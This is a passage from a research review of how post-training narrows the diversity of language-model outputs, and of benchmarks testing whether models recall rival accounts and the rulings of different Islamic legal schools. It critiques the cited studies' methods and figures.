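On average, the Think models lost 62 percent of the base model's semantic diversity at supervised fine-tuning and 4 percent at DPO. The Instruct models lost 38 percent at fine-tuning and 23 percent at DPO. The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent. The average Vendi score over the 15 tasks fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

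The table gives the change at fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Task | Think: change by stage | Think: kept | Instruct: change by stage | Instruct: kept | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% | 93% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% | 100% |
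| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% | 95% |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80, −6, +6 | 20% | −37, −44, 0 | 18% | 94% |

The Instruct models' large average loss of variety at DPO came from tasks such as news summaries and algebra. On stories and contested topics, models on both training routes lost most of their variety at supervised fine-tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think models narrowed most on value-laden prompts. On PRISM, one of two datasets they class as value-laden, the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. But the loss was just as steep on news summaries, and the Think model kept 52 percent of its score on WildBench, the other value-laden dataset. A low score on PRISM could mean that a model takes the same side every time, or that it gives every user the same overview of several positions, which would satisfy Overton pluralism.

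Another test used a classifier that judges whether two answers imply or contradict each other. On balance, the finished Think model's answers to PRISM still contradicted one another, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions came from different positions or from incoherence. They also acknowledge that their measures detect narrowing but do not show which perspectives were lost.

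Wording often became more varied while meanings converged. On WritingPrompts, the Think model's lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its semantic diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the lexical rise may reflect base models' tendency to repeat themselves in long texts. Even so, two tellings in quite different sentences may still be the same version.

Switching off the Think model's written reasoning restored little variety in stories or on PRISM. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss lies in the trained weights, not in the format of the answers. In their results for the three summary tasks, however, semantic diversity roughly doubled without the reasoning, although the summaries became much worse.

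### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A loss of variety does no harm if only mistakes disappear, so Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.15 among correct ones, three-quarters of the fall would be a narrowing of correct answers, and the rest would come from the removal of errors.

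Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83 percent of the fall in diversity on a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on one coding test and less than 10 percent on another.

Stories have no correct answer, so this method cannot separate good variety from bad on WritingPrompts. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in at least about 97 percent of comparisons, and some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing. For a traditional tale, a researcher could count every telling that matches a recorded variant as correct. If the researcher accepted only the schoolbook version of *The Silver Comb*, losing the island's ending would count as removing an error.

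### Flatter stories

Embeddings of whole answers show little about how a story changes. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined theme, emotion and style in stories continued by four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and the models after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written from prompts in workshops, and 100 from the self-publishing site StoryStar. Li and colleagues cut every story at four points between 40 and 90 percent of its length, generated five continuations from each point and compared them with the author's ending.

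To measure theme, they embedded each sentence, calculated how much the meaning changed from one sentence to the next, and divided the standard deviation of those changes by their mean. The result is high for a story that stays on one subject and then shifts abruptly, and low for one that moves in even steps. To measure emotion, they used a classifier that gave each sentence a label such as anger, surprise or neutral. To measure how much stories differed from one another in style, they used a different embedding model that responds to style more than content. The results for *New Yorker* stories were as follows.

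| Measure | Human authors | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

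The finished model's stories moved between themes more evenly than the human authors' stories, but no more slowly, since their thematic jumps were slightly larger on average. Conflict, surprise and curiosity declined, while sadness and fear ended slightly above the human level. This resembles smoothing, although Li and colleagues did not check whether the plots stayed the same.

Li and colleagues write that training moved every emotional measure further from the human level. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences. The rate of conflict was 47 percent in the base model and 8 percent in the finished model, which is closer to the human rate of 20 percent.

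The large drop in stylistic variation at fine-tuning also needs correcting, because the base model received only the opening of a story, while the later checkpoints were also instructed to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction, its variation on a matched set of *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 to 0.70 times the human level, with no further training. Fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34. The instruction did not reduce the unevenness of theme, and it reduced emotion much less than training did.

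Because the instruction was to keep the author's tone, style and voice, the experiment also tests steerable pluralism. The finished model did poorly. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least emotional collections in the human endings, but by only 3.3 points in the model's. The three collections also became almost indistinguishable in style. *The New Yorker*'s stories changed most because they were furthest from the model's usual style to begin with.

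Li and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts in three other families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and again found that the tuned models' stories were less varied in theme and emotion. The results for style were less consistent, and the Llama model's stories became more varied in two of the three collections. No readers took part, so the study does not establish whether people notice the loss of variety.

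### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) studied the stories models write when the user specifies nothing about them. They sent five requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent. Claude gave 56 percent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

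Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so the main figure is less surprising than it sounds. The comparison with human writing does not have this weakness, and there "Elias" occurred about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

They then searched Olmo 3's public training data for the source. "Elias" appeared about 4 times per million words in the fiction used for pretraining, 53 times per million in the stories used for later training, and 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used for later training, about 4 percent, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0 percent in the fine-tuning data to 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data.

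Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain the pattern. They speculate that alignment training steers models toward the safest stories, since many of the others contain adult material or copyrighted characters. Sharpening alone would not produce this result, but giving safer stories higher rewards could.

A simpler explanation, ordinary imitation, could account for more of the pattern than the overall 4 percent suggests if lighthouse stories make up a large share of the training replies to bare requests like "Write a story". Many of the stories used in later training are fan fiction, which probably answered detailed requests, while the lighthouse stories cluster among the more generic ones. Hamilton and Mimno also sampled only finished models and did not retrain one without the lighthouse stories, so they could not establish which stage was responsible.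 The other three companies' training data are private.

### How much of the loss is due to RLHF

In the Olmo experiments, the Think models had lost 62 percent of their semantic diversity before preference tuning began, so the claim that preference tuning is the main cause of the loss is too strong. Critics commonly blame RLHF, which the experiments did not test in the strict sense, because the models learned preferences through DPO and GPT models judged some of the preference pairs.

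In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also attribute much of the loss of diversity to fine-tuning examples that are less varied than the pretraining text. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning has no built-in bias toward collapse, and that its effect depends on the model and the data.

The Instruct models fit this account, but they do not isolate the effect of data, because developers fine-tuned them from the Think model rather than directly from the base model. That Think model had kept only 38 percent of the base model's diversity. Training on broader data raised the figure to 62 percent, though some of this recovery may have come from the retraining itself rather than the new examples. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the figure for the Instruct models fell to 34 percent, slightly below the Think models' 38 percent.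 Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the composition of the data is associated with when and how sharply diversity falls, but not with how much remains at the end.

DPO clearly contributes to the loss of diversity too, and its share depends on what researchers measure. When Li and colleagues compared five continuations of the same opening, variation in style fell to 83 percent of the base model's level after fine-tuning and to 37 percent after DPO. In the smaller Instruct models, fine-tuning affected variation in the meaning of stories far more than DPO did. The two experiments also differ in model size, task and sampling temperature, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

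The rewards for the RL-Zero models covered mathematics, code and instruction following, but not the quality of stories, and the judge rated their stories about level with the base model's. Training that barely affects a task should preserve its variety, so these results are weak evidence against reinforcement learning as a cause of collapse, and against the argument by Sinha and colleagues that maximising expected reward is enough to cause it. Where the reward did apply, the results were mixed. The models rewarded for code kept about 90 percent of the base model's diversity on code, while reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's diversity on school mathematics problems by a further 37 percent.

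A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on narrow data and one on broad data, apply the same preference tuning to both, and compare the results. Until someone runs this test, the evidence suggests that both fine-tuning and preference tuning reduce diversity, and that the fine-tuning data affects how much each stage removes.

### From new stories to inherited ones

None of these tasks involves a traditional tale. Models write new stories in WritingPrompts and the lighthouse study and continue modern fiction in Li and colleagues' work, while PRISM concerns opinions. A new story has no recorded variants, so a fall in diversity is not in itself an error. For a traditional tale, repeating the same version may even be accurate, as it could be for *Counting Out Pay*.

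The percentages therefore cannot be applied to variant traditions. A base model that has memorised one printed text of a tale may have little variety to lose. If it has learned several versions, fine-tuning on examples that each contain one telling could remove more of that variety than DPO does, as it did with stories and contested topics, but nobody has measured this.

Some of the findings are still useful for designing such a test. Varied wording is poor evidence of varied content, so a researcher has to compare motifs and endings. A model may make a storyteller's voice less distinctive even when the user asks it to keep that voice. The lighthouse stories show that what a model writes most often need not be what is most common in print, so its usual version of a tale may not be the one in schoolbooks.

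All three studies record responses to fixed requests, so they do not show whether a model that always gives one version of a tale has retained the others.

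## Tests of whether models remember more than one account

Researchers test what a model has stored with closed-book questions, which it must answer without documents or a web search. Most of these tests accept only one answer, so they cannot detect a second account that the model has also learned. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test in which every question has two accepted answers. Its questions cover details on which web pages disagree, such as dates, death tolls and prices, but it has no section on myths or folktales.

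### How ElephantBench works

Pan and colleagues began with web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected. Developers are less likely to repeat such pages during training, so facts found there should be relatively rare. The construction had four steps:

1. A language model labelled each page by subject, and pages with the same label became candidate pairs. Software added pairs that mentioned the same entity or event.
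2. The language model read both pages in each pair and recorded whether they agreed about the same fact, contradicted each other or did neither.
3. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote two questions for each of 4,127 contradictions, one naming the subject and one describing it through clues.
4. One model checked that the pages stated both answers, and another searched the web for independent support for each. Three of the researchers then reviewed the questions and kept 1,094 of the original 8,254.

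One question is about Mother Teresa's reported birth date. The film database IMDb gives 26 August 1910, while the website Poem of Quotes gives 27 August.

GPT-5.6-Sol also graded the answers, and human annotators agreed with its grades 90 to 93 percent of the time. Complete recall (C) means that an answer contains both accounts and no wrong one. Partial recall (P) means that it contains one account and no wrong one. Failed recall (F) covers answers with neither account, as well as answers that endorse a wrong value. Conditional completeness (K) leaves out the failures:

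K = C / (C + P)

Kimi-K3, the highest scorer, gave both accounts on 573 questions (52.38 percent), gave one on 495 (45.25 percent) and failed on 26. When it recalled anything correctly, it gave both accounts 53.65 percent of the time, which is its K (52.38 / (52.38 + 45.25)).

### Half the questions get half an answer

Pan and colleagues tested 32 models. The table gives the three best and four smaller ones, in percent.

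| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.38 | 45.25 | 2.38 | 53.65 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.37 | 47.44 | 2.19 | 51.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18 | 47.17 | 2.65 | 51.55 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.27 | 59.23 | 8.50 | 35.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.88 | 58.59 | 29.52 | 16.86 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.69 | 39.03 | 51.28 | 19.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.65 | 17.00 | 81.35 | 8.82 |

The best models gave only one of the two accounts on nearly half of the questions. They failed outright on fewer than 3 percent, so a conventional test that accepted either answer would have scored them at about 97 percent.

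Larger models did better, but more than half of the improvement was in partial recall. From the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the one with 397 billion, the failure rate fell by 73 percentage points, while partial recall rose by 42 points and complete recall by 31.

K is harder to compare across models because each model's K covers only the questions it did not fail. Qwen3.5-4B has a higher K than Gemma-4-31B, even though it gave both accounts on fewer questions. Qwen3.5-4B failed about half of the questions, and the remaining ones may have been easier.

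Letting a model reason before answering raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol and 13 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters gained 0.7 to 4.4 points, while the two smallest Qwen3.5 models did very slightly worse.

Different models also missed different accounts. At least one of the 32 models gave both accounts on 81.2 percent of the questions, and every model left out at least one account on the other 206. Kimi-K3 alone gave both on 52.4 percent.

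### How exposure affects each account

Most of these models' training data is private, so Pan and colleagues estimated exposure from the web collection used to build the test. They counted the pages that supported each account, excluding those used to write the question. They then estimated the change in recall, in percentage points, when support for one account rose by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale and support for the other stayed the same.

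| More pages supporting | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models failed less often when the common account appeared on more pages, but they then usually gave only one account. They were more likely to recall both when the less common account appeared on more pages. If the same is true of tales, 900 more copies of the schoolbook version of *The Silver Comb* would help a model tell the story but not recall the island's ending, which would require more copies of the island's version.

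This association may not come entirely from memory, because an account that few pages support is more likely to be a mistake, and a model may leave it out for that reason. Pan and colleagues would need to separate errors from legitimate disagreements to tell how much of the effect comes from memory.

Research on facts with a single answer also links recall to frequency. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an OLMo model with seven billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The model's training text is public, so they could count the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

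The document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 in English, where it classified 82 percent of the facts correctly. It was 12 in Spanish and 2,506 in Catalan, so there is no general minimum. The model still recalled some facts that were rare in one language, mainly because it had learned them from English. A variant that exists only in Catalan would not get this help, and the model might even replace it with the dominant version from an English retelling.

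In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each Wikipedia passage, including mentions by pronoun or nickname, and then trained models on the text. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact predicted recall better than the popularity of either. For facts that appeared often, correct recall was also associated with passages that named both explicitly. This could matter for folktales because a transcript may never name the village or storyteller its version comes from, so a model might learn the ending without linking it to either.

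Among these models, the larger ones did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but little better on rarer ones. The largest had only one billion parameters, though, and much larger models do recall rarer material. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, while those from the 405-billion-parameter base version had a median of 806.

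Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications in the index. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. They extrapolated this figure far beyond the sizes of the models they tested, and they used the number of publications on a topic as a proxy for how often it appears in training text.

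The smallest models often filled gaps with something familiar. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were to the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. A model with a weak memory of a tradition might similarly change the names and places in the dominant version and present the results as different variants.

### Forgotten or left unsaid

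The ElephantBench prompt tells models to "state all the values you recall" if they remember that reputable sources disagree, in at most three sentences. That is enough space for two dates. If a model gives only one, this is therefore better evidence of forgetting than it would be after an ordinary question, which doesn't invite a second answer.

But the instruction covers only disagreements between reputable sources, so a model can follow it and still leave out an account it could have given. When Pan and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B when Marilyn Monroe died, it gave 5 August 1962 and added that some biographies suggest 4 August. With reasoning switched on, the same model gave only 5 August and stated that no reputable source had a different date. Its weights were the same both times, so the second answer is not evidence that the other date was missing from them.

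GPT-5.6-Sol's 14-point gain with reasoning supports the same conclusion. Reasoning does not add facts to a model's weights, although it can help a model guess, so GPT-5.6-Sol's weights probably already contained some of the accounts missing from its quicker answers.

Pan and colleagues also measured the probability four models assigned to a short reply containing both accounts. This probability tended to be lower on questions where the model had given only one account. That is consistent with the model remembering the missing account less well, but it would also occur if later training had made the model less likely to mention a doubtful claim.

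In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to test storage and recall separately. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To check recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two asked for the answer, and two gave the answer and asked for the subject. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to get all four right in more than half of its attempts.

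The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. With reasoning, they still could not recall 11 to 12 percent. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 percent from the most-visited pages and 63.3 percent from the least-visited.

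Given these results, it is risky to assume that a model has forgotten an account because it does not mention it. The results do not show that models have stored 95 percent of the rarer accounts in ElephantBench, because even little-visited Wikipedia articles are more likely to appear in training text than a claim from a rejected web page. The recall standard is also strict, since a fact counts as unrecalled if the model fails even one backward question.

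None of these studies tested whether a model could continue a page containing the less common account when given its opening. A researcher could run the same test on a folktale by supplying the upper-valley opening of *The Silver Comb* and checking whether the brother drowns in the model's continuation. The opening would have to stop before any hint of the ending, or the model could guess it.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) bears on whether learning one account erases another. The researchers trained four small models on invented biographies. For 1,000 people, two biographies disagreed about one detail, such as the person's university. Another 1,000 people had a single biography. The researchers then tracked the models' predictions through their layers, the successive steps by which a model computes its next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell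 steadily until about layer 40. It then rose in the model trained on conflicting biographies, as rival answers gained probability, but kept falling in a copy trained without the conflicts. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

So a model can hold two incompatible accounts and select one only at the end of its computation. But the two biographies were equally common, while a rare variant may be outnumbered by hundreds of copies of the dominant one.

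Comparing accounts in pairs can also make a model appear to prefer one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a question whose correct answer makes up half of the training examples, while several wrong answers share the other half. A model that reproduces these frequencies exactly will give the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong one. Similarly, the forgiving river appears in half of the recordings of *The Silver Comb*, and four other endings share the rest. A researcher could avoid this problem by comparing the probability of the forgiving river with the combined probability of the other four endings.

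### Accounts that are simply wrong

ElephantBench requires independent support for each answer, but this does not ensure that both answers are reasonable. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and baptised on 27 August, and she regarded the second date as her "true birthday". Eighteen of the 32 models received full credit on the question about her birthday, typically by explaining both dates. Thirteen received partial credit, as would any model that gave only the correct birth date.

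Some of the released questions for *Blind Men and the Elephant* have clearer problems. One accepts both Honolulu and Mombasa as Barack Obama's birthplace, so a model that gives only the true answer, Honolulu, counts as incomplete. Another gives Leo Tolstoy's birth date as both 28 August and 9 September 1828, which are the same day in the old and new Russian calendars. A question about the Columbine school shooting accepts death tolls of 13 and 15, which differ because the higher figure includes the two attackers.

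Some questions also reveal that sources disagree, although Pan and colleagues had told the question writer not to mention this. One about Shakespeare's birth contrasts sources that give a specific day with those that say the date is not known, which gives away "unknown", one of the two accepted answers.

Other questions repeat the same dispute. At least ten ask for the worldwide death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, but the accepted pairs of estimates vary, so an answer of 50 to 100 million could be complete on one question and partial on another. The 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts, which makes the test smaller than it appears.

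Errors and false claims lower the complete recall score below what a careful model should achieve, while hints raise it. Pan and colleagues do not report scores for legitimate disagreements alone, so the size of either effect is unclear. The figure of nearly half is best read as how often strong models gave only one of two documented claims, and in some of those cases they were right to leave out the other.

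### From a disputed date to a variant

A few questions come closer to contested history. One is how many people died in the Wounded Knee massacre of 1890, for which both 153 and more than 300 are accepted answers. Another is whether the death of the activist Rachel Corrie in Gaza was an accident or murder. An answer that leaves out one account in these cases hides a disagreement that matters to the people involved, and a summary of testimony could do the same.

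Most disputed dates, such as Mother Teresa's birthday, have one right answer that better evidence can establish. But no evidence could show that Ravana was really a demon rather than the noble man of Vimalasuri's Jain Ramayana. There is good reason for a model to drop a mistaken date, but that reason does not apply to a variant of a myth such as the Jain telling.

Variants of a story also take longer to tell than a date, which a model can show it remembers in a few words. A model might mention that a Jain Ramayana exists without being able to tell it, or recall the right events but attach them to the wrong tradition. ElephantBench doesn't measure either problem. It also doesn't measure blending, because two birth dates can't be combined into a plausible third. Each model answered each question only once, whereas coverage counts the variants that appear across many answers.

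Well-known traditions may be easier for models than these facts in one respect. Thirty of the 32 models gave both accepted estimates on one of the influenza questions, and 23 gave both views on whether the Little Ice Age was global or regional. None gave both founding years for Grameen Bank, 1974 and 1976. Historians and climate scientists treat the first two questions as disputed, so a single document often contains both positions. The bank's two dates are more likely to appear on separate pages. If this explains the difference, models should recall rival versions best where scholars have compared them in writing, as they often have in religious scholarship, and worst where each version survives in a separate transcript.

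## Tests on recognised religious disagreement

Islamic law suits such a test because its scholars have compared rival positions in writing for centuries. Sunni Muslims recognise four schools of law, or madhhabs: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each has its own methods for deriving rulings from the Qur'an and from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said, did or approved. The schools often agree, and where they differ, Sunni scholars regard all four positions as valid. Such disagreement is called *ikhtilaf* in Arabic. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of congregational prayer. Shafi'i jurists consider it a duty of the community as a whole, Hanbali jurists consider it a duty of each individual, and Maliki jurists only recommend it.

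A school's ruling is not an error that a model should leave out, unlike some of the second accounts in ElephantBench. Omitting it has practical consequences, because a Maliki who receives an unlabelled Hanbali ruling may follow a rule that the Maliki school does not endorse. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that Malaysian scholars recommend that AI systems either name the school they follow or present answers from several sources.

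### 800 questions with four right answers

IslamicMMLU contains 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Qur'an, hadith and law. On 800 of the law questions, all four options are correct because each is the ruling of one school of law. The options are not labelled by school. Abdelaal and colleagues used language models to extract the rulings from 'Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four schools and to write the questions. A professor at Al-Azhar University reviewed a sample of 213 law questions and approved 207.

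The researchers put each question to 26 models and counted how often each model chose each school. They treated a share of 25 percent per school as no preference. Another possible baseline is each school's share of followers.

Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools almost equally often, whereas GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6 percent of the time. Models built for Arabic leaned toward the Hanafi school, choosing its ruling 32 to 33 percent of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that this reflects training data from the Gulf, but Saudi Arabia and Qatar traditionally follow the Hanbali school.

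### A significance test that does not match the shares

Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether such preferences could be due to chance. For each school, the test takes the difference between the actual and expected number of choices, squares it and divides by the expected number. The chi-squared statistic is the sum of these values over the four schools. With 800 answers, the expected number is 200 per school.

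A share of 35.6 percent is 285 answers, which adds 85²/200, or 36.1, to GPT-5.1's chi-squared. The total is lowest if the other 515 answers are spread evenly over the remaining three schools, which adds another 12.0. The chi-squared must therefore be at least 48.

Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0019, which corresponds to a chi-squared of about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded this value, with 16.06. But GPT-5.1's share implies a value three times as high, and the Arabic models' shares imply values of at least 21 to 27. With a chi-squared of 16.06, Claude Opus 4.5 cannot have chosen any school more than 31.1 percent of the time, so its preference must have been weaker than GPT-5.1's.

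Missing answers could explain the conflict only if GPT-5.1 had given valid answers to fewer than 250 of the 800 questions. That is unlikely, since it scored 81.5 percent on the other 3,200 law questions, which used the same format. Most likely, either the reported shares or the reported test results are wrong.

The result for Gemini 3 Flash is not affected, because its chi-squared of 0.32 means every school's share was within one percentage point of 25. If the shares are correct, several of the other models have clear preferences, but for different schools, while if the test results are correct, hardly any of them has a detectable preference. The models do not converge on one dominant school in either case, and even GPT-5.1 chose other schools nearly two-thirds of the time.

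GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions, so its choices may partly reflect how it worded the options. Abdelaal and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to choose more evenly, but this correlation relies on the same doubtful measurements of bias.

### What an even balance can hide

A model that chooses each school's option equally often can still favour one ruling, because several schools may share it. One of the 800 questions concerns a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option says the marriage is valid, though the guardian may object, and the other three say it is invalid or void. A model that chose among the options at random would therefore answer three times out of four that she could not marry this way.

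A model could score as perfectly balanced without ever giving a minority ruling. Suppose three schools agree and one dissents on each of the 800 questions, and each school dissents on 200 of them. A model that never chooses the dissenting ruling, and divides its choices equally among the schools, would choose each school 200 times. Its chi-squared would be zero, the best possible score. The real questions do not all follow this pattern, but Abdelaal and colleagues do not report how often the four options differ in substance.

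The balance is also across different questions, and a model answered each one only once, at a temperature of 0. A model might always give the Hanafi ruling on marriage and the Maliki ruling on fasting. Its overall shares could look even, although everyone who asked about marriage would get the same school's ruling. To test distributional pluralism, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times.

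The IslamicMMLU prompt instructed models to choose "the correct answer" and reply with a single letter, so no answer could mention the disagreement. A model that would normally explain all four positions had to give just one, like a model that had learned only one. The test therefore shows which school a model picks when forced to choose, but not whether it would tell a user about the others.

### Asking for a school by name

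A user who follows a school can ask a model for that school's ruling, which tests steerable pluralism. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, FiqhQA, named after the Arabic word for jurisprudence, *fiqh*. It has 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting and divorce, with a reference answer from each school in both Arabic and English. One question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe it, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not.

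Six models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own, as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models. The last row gives GPT-4o's accuracy on IslamicMMLU questions about each school.

| Model and test | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FiqhQA in English | 56 | 37 | 41 | 49 |
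| Gemini 2.0 Flash, FiqhQA in English | 50 | 34 | 36 | 42 |
| Fanar, FiqhQA in English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, FiqhQA in Arabic | 30 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, FiqhQA in Arabic | 31 | 17 | 28 | 26 |
| Fanar, FiqhQA in Arabic | 31 | 23 | 28 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, IslamicMMLU | 75.9 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 83.7 |

GPT-4o's accuracy in English was 19 percentage points higher for the Hanafi school than for the Maliki. With 120 questions per school, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, though a gap of a few points could be. Gemini's gap was nearly as wide, at 16 points, although Atif and colleagues write that Gemini did not show this disparity.

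The researchers suspect that models do better on the Hanafi school because more Hanafi material is available online. This would fit tests of other facts, which have linked frequency to recall, but they did not measure the training data. The Hanafi reference answers may also be more reliable, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes. However, better reference answers should have helped every model, and in English, Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, did no better on Hanafi questions than on Maliki ones.

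On IslamicMMLU, GPT-4o did worst on the Hanafi school and best on the Hanbali. The two tests differ in format, source and subject matter, so a model's apparent strength in one school may not carry over to another test.

On average, 28 percent of GPT-4o's answers were fully correct in Arabic, compared with 46 percent in English, even though the rulings came from an Arabic encyclopedia. Most of the difference was due to more partly correct answers in Arabic, since wrong answers rose only from 17 percent in English to 19 percent in Arabic. GPT-4o's grading also matched human grading less closely in Arabic, so grading may account for some of the gap.

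Newer models have done better, at least at recognising rulings. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 87 and 92 percent on IslamicMMLU's questions about each of the four schools. Picking a ruling from four options is easier than stating it unprompted, but the scores suggest that a strong model has learned much of what each school holds. If such a model gives only one ruling in conversation, it has probably learned the others too but omitted them.

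Atif and colleagues acknowledge that under FiqhQA's scoring, extra relevant information could lower a response from fully to partly correct. In a second experiment, on when models decline to answer, they instructed models to mention disagreement only if it existed within the named school. These rules make sense when a user wants one school's position, but a model that gave the Maliki ruling and added that Shafi'i jurists disagree might lose credit for doing what Overton pluralism requires.

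Schools can also disagree while using the same word. *Wajib*, often translated as "obligatory", has a specific legal meaning in the Hanafi school, while other schools use it interchangeably with *fard*, another term for a duty. The grading instructions did not cover such differences, so an answer could use the same word as the reference answer and still misstate how strong the duty is.

### Comparing the schools

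A model that knows each school's ruling may still be unable to explain how the schools differ. IslamicLegalBench seems well suited to testing this. Elmahjub and colleagues drew its 718 questions from 38 legal texts written over some 1,200 years, and included the Twelver Shi'i, Zaydi and Zahiri schools as well as the four main Sunni schools. GPT-5 did best of the nine models they tested, with 67.65 percent correct.

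Only five questions, however, call for a synthesis across schools, so each was worth 20 percentage points. Scores on them ranged from 0 to 80 percent. GPT-5's score rose from 20 to 60 percent when the prompt included worked examples, a difference of two questions. The sample question contrasts Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, who both belonged to the Hanafi school, so it doesn't compare two schools.

IslamicMMLU has 780 questions in its comparative category, but the results are unclear. Abdelaal and colleagues write that the top model scored 76.7 percent, but their table lists several models at 80 percent or more. All but one of the 26 scores in the table's comparative column match a whole number of correct answers out of 35, which suggests that they are based on only 35 questions. Neither benchmark reliably measures how well models compare schools.

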